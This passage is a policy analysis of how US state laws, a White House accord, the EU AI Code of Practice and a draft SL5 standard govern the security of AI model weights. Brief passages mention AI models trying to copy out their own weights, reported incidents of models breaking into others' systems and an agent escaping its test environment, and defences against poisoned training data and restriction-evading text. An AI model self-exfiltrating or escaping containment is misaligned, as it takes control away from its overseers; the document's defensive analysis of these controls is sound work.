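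The auditor must also give "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. The only example in the text is the appointment and empowerment of senior staff responsible for implementation, which suggests that the legislators had management in mind, though the phrase could also cover whether the security works. An ambitious auditor might report on both, but the law lets the developer choose the auditor, and the developer may prefer one who reports only on management.

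Even a narrow audit would be useful because it could reveal, for example, that a developer that promised encryption forgot to encrypt a backup. The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and to other material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take nothing away. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, which predates the final Act, skipping the audit is itself a violation that can lead to a fine.

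Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. As a result, the auditor and the developer may be the only people who read the important parts about weight security.

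### California's verifiers and auditor registry

California added two laws on outside evaluators on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The office of Senator McNerney, SB 813's author, calls that law's framework voluntary and flexible. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

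An auditor who assesses weight security against state law has to use SB 53, and therefore whatever the developer has written in its framework. AB 1405 applies to auditors and does not set how well the weights should be protected.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The minimum set would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced set would have identified systems that went substantially beyond it. The state could have used the advanced set to define good weight security without making it compulsory. The signed law instead puts the scheme under the existing Government Operations Agency, so any benchmark for weights will depend on how that agency uses its role.

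### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

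The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The internal controls are for monitoring what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and making sure that models don't hack into systems. The quoted commitments don't mention weights. A company could decide that guarding weights belongs under cybersecurity, but the accord is mainly about what models might do to others rather than theft from the developer.

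The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company intends to log every transfer of weights and its logs are complete, the control is operating as intended, even if nobody reads the logs until the following week. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document neither sets up a common auditor nor specifies a single method of testing.

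The accord could still affect weight security, because the companies also agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices. The state laws require each framework to describe how the developer incorporates industry-consensus best practices. If the companies agreed on a list of controls for weights, every large developer would have to say publicly how it uses that list. A developer could probably ignore most of the list, but it would have to account for that publicly.

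### When a company rewrites its own policy

The California legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some were not reporting consistently or fully enough. SB 53 made the frameworks enforceable in court but still lets companies write their own.

The value of a company's security promise to an outsider depends on which attackers it names, whether its controls are commitments or only illustrations, whether it cites a known scale such as RAND's, and who can change the text. The state laws don't require a company to name attackers, commit to particular controls, or cite a scale, and the company can change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change, and the laws set no test for a good justification.

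A developer under these rules does not need a substitution clause. If it wants to replace encryption with another measure, it can edit its framework, explain why, and assess itself against the new version. It can also change the goal, which a substitution clause would not normally allow.

Anthropic changed a goal in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, by narrowing the range of insiders covered by ASL-3, a security standard in its own safety policy. The wording of such a promise matters because insiders differ so much in what they can access. Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees promises to protect its weights from all of them, then excludes the 100 who work on the systems that hold the weights. The promise still covers 95% of the staff, but it leaves out the people who could steal the weights most easily. Because SL3 covers insiders, the developer could no longer claim that level based on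 its promise.

A company can have a decent reason for such a change. Defending against a trusted administrator is expensive and can slow down research, and keeping a narrow promise is better than quietly breaking a broad one. But a company that simply found the old promise inconvenient would give the same reason. Even if the published justification is sincere, an outsider can't test it without knowing what the controls would have cost and how the company estimated the threat.

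### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework and can compare it with saved earlier versions to see what has changed. This has some value because a developer that weakens a promise has to do so publicly.

Checking whether the developer keeps its promises is much harder. All three laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity, which could easily cover the details of how a company guards its weights. The company must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it can without revealing the secret, describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal. The redactions are reasonable, since a complete public account of the defences would help a thief, but they mean that a reader may learn that a company limits access to its weights without learning how many people still have it.

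Employees can fill some of this gap. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. A security engineer who finds that a promised control doesn't exist can report that the company has broken its own framework. If the control exists but is useless, the engineer has a harder case, because the framework may not have promised that it would work. The engineer would then need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

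The Illinois auditors will be able to check promises more systematically from 2028, but these laws do not require the auditors or anyone else to decide whether the promised security is strong enough for the model it protects.

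## The EU Code of Practice and its rule on substitute controls

Like the American state laws, the European Union's AI Act specifies only the outcome that weight security must achieve. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act lists specific controls. A developer that signs the code may replace any of these controls if it explains the replacement in writing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI.

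### The legal duty and the voluntary Code

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the article requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents, and ensure the models' cyber and physical security. CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" on how developers should do this.

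The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) in July 2025 as one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it, including Markus Anderljung, who also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*. The Code's security rules are close to the middle position that paper suggested.

Signing is voluntary. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty, because regulators will assume that a developer following the Code complies with the Act. That assumption probably has limits, since signatories accepted in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance. The published signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار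 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### The attackers a developer must plan for

The Code's security rules begin with Commitment 6 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the final text. A signatory must protect a model until it securely deletes the weights or makes them publicly available for download. A model that customers use over the internet is therefore still covered, which avoids the confusion over "unreleased" weights in the state laws.

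A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. The Code doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is worse overall but better at something dangerous, such as finding software flaws.

Measure 6.1 then requires the developer to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. RAND's SL3 uses the same figures for a crime syndicate, but in dollars. The Code's definition of insiders also covers an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out.

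The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", but the developer decides which actors to expect. The Code doesn't mention foreign intelligence services here. A leading developer could hardly claim that no state was interested in its weights, but it could describe a fairly weak state attack and plan for that attack.

Unlike RAND's definition of SL3, Measure 6.1 sets no minimum probability that the defences will succeed. Two developers could therefore name the same attacker in their Security Goals even if one aims to stop nine attacks out of ten and the other six.

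### How Appendix 4 pairs objectives with controls

Appendix 4 lists 25 mitigation objectives in five groups, covering general computer security, the weights themselves, the software that can reach them, insiders, and checks on whether the defences work. Each objective is paired with one or more controls, introduced by the word "through". The second group, Appendix 4.2, has six of these pairs, including the four below.

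| Mitigation objective | Listed control |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store them |
| Prevent unauthorised access to weights in transport and in storage | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module |
| Prevent unauthorised access to weights during use | Confidential computing, "as appropriate", in hardware-based and attested environments |
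| Prevent unauthorised physical access to systems that host the weights | Entry to data centres for required staff only, with regular inspections |

With 256-bit security, an attacker guessing the key would face about 2^256 possibilities, far too many for any computer to search. An attacker who found the key would not need to guess, so the Code also specifies storing it on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that makes keys hard for other software on the machine to copy.

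Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running by keeping the decrypted copy in a sealed-off part of the hardware. "Attested" means the hardware can prove which software it is running before it receives the key. RAND put confidential computing in its SL4 benchmark, so the Code lists a control from one level above the level that corresponds to its minimum attacker.

These objectives are narrower than the reasons in RAND's table of weight controls, which are nearly identical for encryption and guards. Under the Code, a developer couldn't replace all its encryption with guards, because the second objective covers weights in transport. It might try to do so for stored weights, by arguing that nobody can reach the disks. But the Code has a separate objective for physical access, which suggests that the drafters wanted encryption to work even when the guards fail. The Code doesn't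 settle the point, because none of its objectives mentions stolen disks.

### What a substitute has to achieve

Under Measure 6.2, a developer that deviates from a listed control must implement "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives".

The developer doesn't need a particular reason to deviate. The clause gives the developer's organisation and digital infrastructure only as examples, introduced with "e.g.", so cost or convenience would also be acceptable. Payment-card rules are stricter because a firm must document a constraint that prevents it from using the listed control.

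A broad right to deviate is useful when a listed control is very specific. For example, the Code specifies that encryption keys be stored on a Trusted Platform Module. A developer with thousands of servers might prefer to keep its keys in a few dedicated security devices that the servers share, which could protect the keys at least as well. Without the right to deviate, the developer would have to choose between following the Code and using what may be the better design.

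The developer has to show that the substitute meets the mitigation objective, but not that it is as strong as the listed control. How much this matters depends on the wording of the objective. If "prevention of unauthorised access" means complete prevention, no substitute can meet it, and neither can encryption, since an insider may be able to use the key. In practice the AI Office will have to accept less than complete prevention, and the obvious benchmark is the protection the listed control would have given.

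Eight of the 25 objectives require only "reduction of the risk", without giving an amount. One of them concerns theft of weights through software interfaces, for which the Code suggests limiting how fast data can leave. A one-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to copy at one megabyte per second, but about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. If a developer replaced the limit with a staff review of an access log every morning, the review would meet the objective as literally worded, because some thieves are slow or careless and it would therefore reduce the risk a little. But a competent thief would finish copying the weights long before staff read the log.

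The Security Goal provides some protection against this reading. Under Measure 6.2 the developer's defences must also meet the goal, so the AI Office could accept that the log reduces the risk and still find that the defences as a whole wouldn't stop ten professionals. But that is harder to show than a missing control, because the developer can reply that its other controls make up for the weak one.

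A developer can replace any of the listed controls with a substitute, including the regular simulated attacks that test the other controls and the background checks on staff with access to weights. It can't replace the mitigation objectives, and its Security Goal must always include the two minimum attackers.

### Who reads the justification, and when

Developers can use a substitute without anyone's approval. They describe it in the Model Report, a document on each model's risks and safeguards that goes to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3, point 3(d), they must include a justification of how the substitute achieves the mitigation objective, but they don't have to explain in the report why they rejected the listed control. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep track of their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so the Office can probably find out the reason if it asks.

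The developer must send the AI Office the report, normally unredacted, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. By then the substitute may have been protecting the weights for months, since the security commitment also applies during training. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later. It must send an interim report in the meantime, but that report can omit the section on security. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before any official reads how its weights are protected.

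The Code doesn't set a deadline for the AI Office to respond or describe what happens if it disagrees. Because silence doesn't amount to approval, a developer could spend a large sum on a substitute and learn a year later that the AI Office considers it inadequate.

The Code also sets no expiry date for a substitute. Developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, and can reconsider the substitute then. They can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, even if attackers have improved. They must also review their overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe their security controls have become materially less effective. Neither the update nor the review requires a new test of the substitute.

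In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the drafters said they had written the chapter assuming it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to narrow the scope.

Suppose ten developers each have two models on the market and replace three listed controls for each model. The AI Office would have 60 justifications to read, and developers would submit revised versions of many of them every six months. With 200 models and three replacements for each, there would be 600. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report by the group Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models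 by 2030.

### Leaving out a control without a substitute

A developer can sometimes leave out a listed control without deviating from the Code. Five of the controls apply only "as appropriate": encryption, confidential computing, outside security reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report flaws. The encryption wording is especially odd, since weights are to be "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate".

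If a developer decides that confidential computing isn't appropriate for its systems, it can argue that it hasn't deviated and owes no justification under point 3(d). The glossary limits this argument by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so inconvenience alone shouldn't make a control inappropriate. The Model Report must also describe all the security controls in use and how they meet the Security Goal. An attentive official could notice that confidential computing is missing, but only by checking for a control the report doesn't mention.

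A further condition limits the objective for outside security reviews to cases where "internal expertise is inadequate". A developer that thinks highly of its security team could conclude that it doesn't need the reviews, even if the team is overconfident and an outside reviewer might help it.

Measure 6.2 also lets developers phase in the required controls as a model becomes more capable. This is reasonable because a model in its first week of training has little value to a thief. A developer could still postpone an expensive control for too long, and the Code doesn't specify what level of capability should trigger each control.

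Together, these provisions give developers a poor incentive. A developer that openly replaces a control has to defend its choice in writing, while one that calls the same control inappropriate or premature may write much less. The simplest fix would be to require a short justification whenever a listed control is missing.

### Recital 6 and equal outcomes

According to Recital 6 of the Code (recital (f) in the official PDF), when developers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, their innovations should count as advances in the state of the art and deserve consideration for wider adoption.

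Recital 6 sets a higher standard than Measure 6.2. "Equal or superior" implies a comparison with what the usual method would have achieved, and "demonstrate" suggests evidence rather than argument. The developer with the morning log would have to show that the log stops as many thefts as the speed limit, and the developer couldn't do that.

But the recital describes which substitutes deserve praise and doesn't limit which ones are allowed, so a developer whose substitute is slightly worse than the listed control can still rely on Measure 6.2 if the substitute achieves the mitigation objective. The AI Office might use the recital to argue for a strict reading of "achieve", since the Code's measures are to be interpreted in light of their purpose. A developer would reply that the drafters used "equal or superior" in the recital but left it out of Measure 6.2.

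The third draft had a similar passage among its drafting principles, but it mentioned only safety outcomes. It favoured "less burdensome" alternatives, whereas the final text refers to greater efficiency. The drafters also promised to support wider adoption, while the recital says only that the innovations merit consideration.

### From the third draft to the final text

The drafters changed their approach to security controls twice. In the third draft, published in March 2025, they said they had moved to an "outcome-based approach" because of complaints that the second draft was too prescriptive. The third draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum and listed controls only as examples. The July version made the listed controls a requirement again but allowed substitutes.

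| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the listed controls | Illustrative examples | Required, unless a substitute achieves the objective |
| Written justification for a substitute | Not required | Required in the Model Report |
| Minimum outside attacker | RAND's SL3, by name | A glossary definition that closely matches SL3 |
| Stronger attackers | At least SL4 or equivalent, if the developer reasonably foresees them | "Other expected threat actors" in the Security Goal |
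| Assets covered | Weights, and also training data, code and algorithmic insights | Mainly the weights |
| Encryption | Always | Always, "as appropriate" |
| Confidential computing | If feasible | As appropriate |
| Published security standards | Controls must accord with standards such as NIST 800-53 | The developer describes how far its controls align with them |

The list became stricter in the final text. Under the third draft, a developer that met SL3 in some other way could ignore every example. The final text also added controls, such as checks for tampering in training data and integrity tests for staff.

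Most of the other changes made the text looser. The clearest example is that the final text dropped the duty to work towards SL4, a named level of protection, and made protection against stronger attackers depend on the developer's own expectations. For confidential computing, it replaced "if feasible" with "as appropriate". This matters because an engineer can establish fairly objectively whether a control is feasible, but whether it is appropriate is more a matter of opinion. The final text also exempts models weaker than a downloadable one, which the third draft's security commitment did not.

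The final text is clearer about the SL3 minimum than the third draft, which left open whether a developer had to satisfy RAND's definition of SL3, its benchmark or both. The final text defines the Security Goal by the attacker and lists its own controls.

It is hard to tell who asked for these changes. The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft, but didn't identify in their note which ones objected to prescriptive security measures. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, criticized the third draft as still inflexible. It proposed merging the security commitment with others that it described as overlapping, but didn't propose changes to particular security controls.

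The final text has no similar note explaining why the list returned. The drafters may have restored it partly because of their own principle that measures should be specific enough for developers to know how to meet them. "Meet at least SL3" was probably too vague for that, and companies that wanted legal certainty may have preferred a list they could depart from.

### Enforcement since August 2026

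The Act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, examine models and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, far above the $1 million or $3 million in the American state laws.

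The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by the 26th. One set went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Some later reports say that all 30 answered questions about security, probably because they confuse the two sets.

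The EU's requests for details of AI developers' security practices cover the theft of weights. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests were mainly about how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing the model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Companies are legally required to answer, but Euractiv reports that they risk a fine for not answering only after a second request.

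In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had written to the two companies about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. According to Euronews, the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The incidents weren't thefts of weights, but they are relevant to one of the controls listed in Appendix 4.4, the use of sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to stop a model from copying itself out. In one incident, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment. A developer can therefore have a listed control in place and still fail to contain a model.

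Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's duties apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before that. This could leave a serious gap in weight security, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months. Signatories have promised to protect such a model, but the Commission issues fines for breaches of the Act, and it is unclear whether the Commission could punish a signatory for breaking a promise that goes beyond the Act.

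No justification for a substitute under Measure 6.2 appears to be public, nor does any Commission finding about one. A request for information doesn't establish a breach, as Arab48 notes. Developers have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk. They may also remove details that would weaken their security. The AI Office may therefore already have records of the first substitutes that the public hasn't seen.

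Outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares companies' published security practices with Measures 6.1 and 6.2. It notes, for example, that Anthropic deployed Sonnet 4.5 under Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard. This shows which standard a company claims to follow, but not which of the Code's controls it has replaced.

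The AI Office may learn more from insiders and incident reports. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, which an engineer could use to report a substitute that doesn't work. The Code also requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Unlike the American laws, it requires this even if no one has been hurt, so a failed substitute could come to light fairly quickly if the developer notices the theft.

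### Developers that haven't signed

A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the developer can show compliance in other appropriate ways. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

A developer that has not signed the Code can choose its controls more freely, but justifying them is harder. A signatory that replaces one control has to explain how the substitute achieves one objective, and can cite the listed controls for the rest. A non-signatory has no agreed objectives or minimum attackers against which to assess its security, so it has to show that its security as a whole is adequate. It could make this easier by adopting Appendix 4 without signing, or by using another published scale such as RAND's.

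The AI Office will probably compare non-signatories with the Code anyway. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour regulators want from developers that take another route. Mätzler interprets the first requests similarly, saying the AI Office expects developers either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, a non-signatory that doesn't encrypt its weights should expect the AI Office to ask what it does instead, even though it never promised to explain this in a Model Report.

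## Detailed control lists: NIST SP 800-53 and the draft SL5 standard

The third draft of the EU Code required developers' controls to be consistent with published standards such as NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue leaves many decisions to the organisation using it, although its more than 1,000 entries make it look highly prescriptive. The draft SL5 standard adapts the catalogue to AI developers and specifies some of what the catalogue leaves open.

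### How NIST's catalogue leaves room for judgement

An organisation starts from a baseline, which is a preselected set of controls, rather than implementing the whole catalogue. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* has a privacy baseline for all systems and three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

The organisation then tailors its baseline. It can leave out controls that don't apply, such as rules for wireless networks in a building that has none, and add others where the risk justifies them. It can also choose compensating controls, which UpGuard's *PL-11*, a vendor's guide to NIST's tailoring requirement, describes as replacements for baseline controls that aren't feasible. NIST expects the organisation to explain why it couldn't use the baseline control and how the replacement gives equivalent protection.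 The EU Code calls for only the second explanation. But under NIST's process the organisation's own leadership accepts the remaining risk, whereas under payment-card rules an outside assessor checks the compensating controls.

Many controls also contain blanks, which give organisations a less obvious kind of discretion. An organisation fills in an "assignment" with its own value and a "selection" from a short list of options. One control, for example, requires an organisation to keep a list of authorised software and review it at an "organization-defined frequency". An auditor could find that a company complies whether it fills in "every week" or "every five years".

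A body with authority over many organisations can fill in the blanks for all of them. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, does this for only some controls. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* gives no values or guidance for the control on spare capacity to absorb a flood of hostile traffic, so each cloud provider must decide how much is enough.

An overlay is a document that adapts the catalogue to one kind of use, partly by filling in blanks. According to NIST's *Overlay Overview*, an overlay can be derived from a baseline or written independently, and it can help a community agree on controls for very specific circumstances. A Corsec newsletter (2026) lists an overlay for high-performance computing among NIST's publications. Filling in a blank turns part of a standard into a rule, in Kaplow's sense. An overlay can fill in one blank and leave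 the next one open, so it doesn't need to be prescriptive or flexible throughout.

### The draft SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a partial overlay on SP 800-53, meant to protect against the state attackers in RAND's top security level. A task force within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, published version 0.1 in March 2026. Its participants come from AI laboratories, data centre operators, chip providers and government, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In the draft, the task force thanks security chiefs and engineers from several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but notes that this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

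The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It expects the standard to matter most for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. The task force argues that much of a model's value at that point comes from internal use, so a developer could isolate the model far more than one that serves the public.

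The developer still decides which models the draft SL5 standard covers, because a "covered model" is one that passes capability thresholds "designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection". A developer that sets its threshold very high could adopt the standard and not have to apply it to any model for years, which gives it more freedom than any substitution clause would.

The document has 43 controls in ten families. Most entries give NIST's text followed by values for its blanks, guidance specific to SL5, or both. Where the task force gives no value, the developer chooses one. The task force says SL5 needs many other controls, and it plans to build the complete version on IL6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that hold secret information. An *SL5 Control Catalog* also starts from IL6 and offers a baseline version of SL5 with optional overlays.

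*About* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) gives 4 June as the date of the latest update, but the version number is still 0.1. The wording of the bandwidth limit described below hasn't changed since March, and the list of open questions is no shorter.

### Mantraps, two-person approval and poisoned data

NIST's control PE-3(8) calls for access control vestibules at "organization-defined locations". Such a vestibule, or mantrap, is a small space between two interlocking doors that stops an intruder from following an employee inside. The SL5 draft specifies these locations as "All Red Zone entry and exit points". Red Zones are the physically hardened areas where a developer may process or store protected information. An inspector can check this control by walking round the building with a floor plan.

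The control's filled-in value covers both entry and exit points, but its guidance mentions only entry points. The next version should add exit points to the guidance, because a thief carrying a drive has to get out of the building.

Control AC-3(2) requires dual authorisation, which means two people must approve certain commands before a system carries them out. NIST leaves the list of commands blank, and the SL5 draft doesn't fill it in. Under the draft's guidance, developers should concentrate on operations involving covered models and the keys that protect them. The guidance also requires at least one of the two people approving a weight operation to be a custodian from the most heavily vetted of five staff tiers.

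The task force has a decent reason to leave this blank, since developers run different software and a list of commands would fit few of them. But a developer could require two approvals for copying weights while letting a single administrator change the list of approvers. The administrator could add an accomplice, and the two could approve the copy even though the developer nominally has dual authorisation. The overlay could prevent this without naming commands, by requiring two approvals for every action that copies, exports or decrypts weights and for every change to the approval system.

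A developer should at least record why it filled a blank as it did. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends documenting the options considered and the reasons for choosing among them. The SL5 entry on dual authorisation doesn't call for this, so an auditor may see the list of commands but not which ones the developer considered and left off.

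Control AC-4(15) has a different problem, which is that nobody knows how to do what the SL5 draft requires. NIST tells organisations to look for "unsanctioned information" in data that passes between parts of a system, and to block it. The SL5 draft defines this information as adversarial content, which includes training data poisoned to plant hidden behaviour in a model and text written to make a model ignore its restrictions. The task force writes that "best-available defensive measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", which are the adversaries SL5 is meant to stop.

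The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and to invest in better detection. Developers also record which version of the detector screened which data, so they can rescan it after the detector improves significantly. Rescanning helps with data still in storage, but a model may already have learned from that data.

The draft is inconsistent about human review. According to its overview, data stays in the staging area until it completes both automated detection and human review. The detailed controls require human review only for data that the detector flags or can't process, and they allow the developer to review just a sample of that data. An attack that fools the detector therefore wouldn't have to be reviewed by a person under the detailed controls.

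An auditor can confirm that the staging area exists and that the developer funds research, but neither fact shows that poisoned data stays out. As with the EU Code's objectives on preventing access, a substitute would also be hard to judge by its objective, because the listed control doesn't achieve that objective either. Testers could at least measure whether the substitute catches more attacks than the best available detector.

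### Why buildings and chips come first

Most of the 43 controls take years to arrange. For example, a developer can't easily add radio shielding to a finished data centre. The draft bases its Red Zones on US intelligence rules for secure rooms, which require walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, no windows unless safety codes demand them, and filtered power to prevent information from leaking through the electricity supply.

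Hardware takes even longer to change. The draft calls for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models, to block the rest of the computer from their memory even if an attacker controls that computer. Chip designers have to include this before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants changes in its 2029 chips has to ask for them now. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* says that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they plan for.

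Prescriptive standards can specify controls before a data centre is designed, an advantage that the usual debate about rules and flexibility tends to miss. Under an outcome-based standard, a developer might open a data centre in 2027 and find out two years later, from a test or a regulator, that the building can't achieve the required result. The developer could still choose its controls, but the good options would be gone. If a standard had required specific controls in 2026, the architects could have included them in the design.

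Experts disagree most about what works at SL5, so early rules for that level are likely to contain expensive mistakes. The draft requires systems that process covered models to be housed in shielded racks that cut radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether a weaker specification would be enough, and whether these systems need a separate rack, room or building. It seems strange to leave the second question open in a document meant to tell people what to build.

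I still expect early rules to work better for the slowest items if the alternative is no protection for years. Unneeded shielding wastes money, whereas a missing chip feature could delay SL5 until the next generation of hardware. But this argument applies only to items that are slow to implement. The list also includes two-person approval, which most companies could set up long before they finished a building.

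### What the bandwidth limit would cost

Under the draft, covered models stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network that run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. The SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* explains that this limit should make stealing the weights infeasible within an acceptable time, even if nobody notices the attempt.

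The draft doesn't set a number for the outbound data limit, because the right limit depends on the attacker and the size of the model. If a developer wants stealing a one-terabyte model to take at least a year, the limit would be about 32 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 8,000 tokens per second, enough for 160 simultaneous users each receiving 50 tokens per second. This could suit an internal research team but not a popular chatbot. The developer would also need a safety margin, since a thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could remove them in three months.

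Developers can stretch the allowance by processing more inside the enclave. For example, they could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer, or send out only the combined results of an experiment.

Training across several sites is much harder. Computers that jointly train a model constantly exchange updates, and a full update can be about as large as the model. The SL5 Task Force's draft confines each Weight Enclave to one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, in practice drives.

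If one training step takes ten seconds, computers in a single building can exchange updates 8,640 times a day, while two buildings that rely on a daily courier can do so only once. The task force says that training split this way "may prove infeasible" or need very different methods. Its example of daily exchanges by physical media during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is speculative. A developer that can't make this work would need a single site with enough power and chips for the whole training run.

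The task force lists this among its main open questions and invites other approaches. It is also unsure whether encrypted long-distance links could resist a state attacker, even with two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. If they could, there would be a reasonable case for relaxing the rule.

### Whether the draft allows substitutes

The SL5 draft has no general substitution clause. It does allow other measures in a few specific places.

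| Listed requirement | When another measure is allowed | What the other measure must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded racks that meet a US National Security Agency specification | At any time | "Equivalent" shielding |
| Bandwidth limit on Weight Enclaves | When the model isn't much larger than the data that has to leave | Not specified |
| Several suppliers for critical parts | When the market has too few suppliers | Compensation for the supply-chain risk, with no level given |
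| Full vetting before access | When a person needs provisional access during vetting | Whatever a separate document on staff tiers requires |

The first of these is the easiest to apply, because an engineer can measure how much radio signal escapes from a rack. The second is the most worrying, because a developer with a small but capable model can't rely on the bandwidth limit and needs "alternative controls", and the draft doesn't describe what those controls must do. Better monitoring can't replace the limit, which is supposed to work even when nobody notices a theft. The draft would be stronger if it stated that alternative controls must meet the same condition.

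It is less clear whether a developer could replace a control that isn't in the table, such as a mantrap. The overlay tailors NIST's controls "without replacing base requirements", and NIST's process allows compensating controls. A developer could argue that it may tailor the overlay again, but the task force could reply that this would defeat the purpose of filling in the blanks. Neither argument has strong support in the text, and an added sentence in the next version could settle the question.

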